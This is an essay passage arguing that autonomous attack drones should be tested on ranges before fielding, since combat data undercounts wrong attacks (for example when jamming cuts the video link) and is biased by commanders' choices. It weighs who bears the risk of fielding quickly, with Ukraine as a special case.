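An army can learn from combat only what it observes. Suppose it flies 1,000 drone missions. The video link works in 700 of them, and the drones make one wrong attack. In the other 300, jamming cuts the link, and the drones make six. The army sees one wrong attack in 700 missions, or about 0.14 per cent, but the true rate across all 1,000 is 0.7 per cent, about five times as high. On a test range, testers would know what every target was, so they could count wrong attacks even when the link was cut.

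Commanders also choose when to launch. If they avoid villages because they don't trust the drone there, its combat record will contain few mistakes near villages, and a later commander could take that as proof that the drone is safe to use there. A tester can remove the warhead and send the drone to places a sensible commander would avoid.

The worst failures take longest to discover in combat and do the most harm before they are discovered. Suppose an army promises to withdraw a drone after three confirmed attacks on civilian vehicles, but can confirm only one in five. On average, the drone will have made 15 such attacks before the army withdraws it. The ability to fix a fault quickly doesn't help until someone has noticed it. An enemy may also find the fault first and learn to steer the drone towards the army's own troops or a civilian bus.

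Defenders of combat testing can fairly reply that range trials miss things too, and that every army keeps learning after it fields a weapon. The disagreement is about which faults an army should leave to be found in combat. It seems reasonable to leave a weak radio or a short battery life, because the drone falls in a field and the company sends a better one. But it doesn't seem reasonable to leave recognition software that confuses buses with troop carriers, since testers can check for that mistake beforehand with pictures, simulation and an empty bus.

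When a weapon is fielded quickly, the people who benefit are often not the ones harmed if it fails. Officials meet their deadlines, and companies get paid and receive valuable data. Soldiers get the weapon sooner, but some of them may be near it when it goes wrong. Civilians around the target bear much of the risk and have no say in the decision.

In Ukraine these groups overlap more than usual. Ukrainians are defending their own country, many of the civilians near the fighting are their fellow citizens, and they would suffer greatly if they lost the war. They have a stronger claim to accept the risks of a partly tested weapon than an army at peace, or one that plans to fight in another country's towns.
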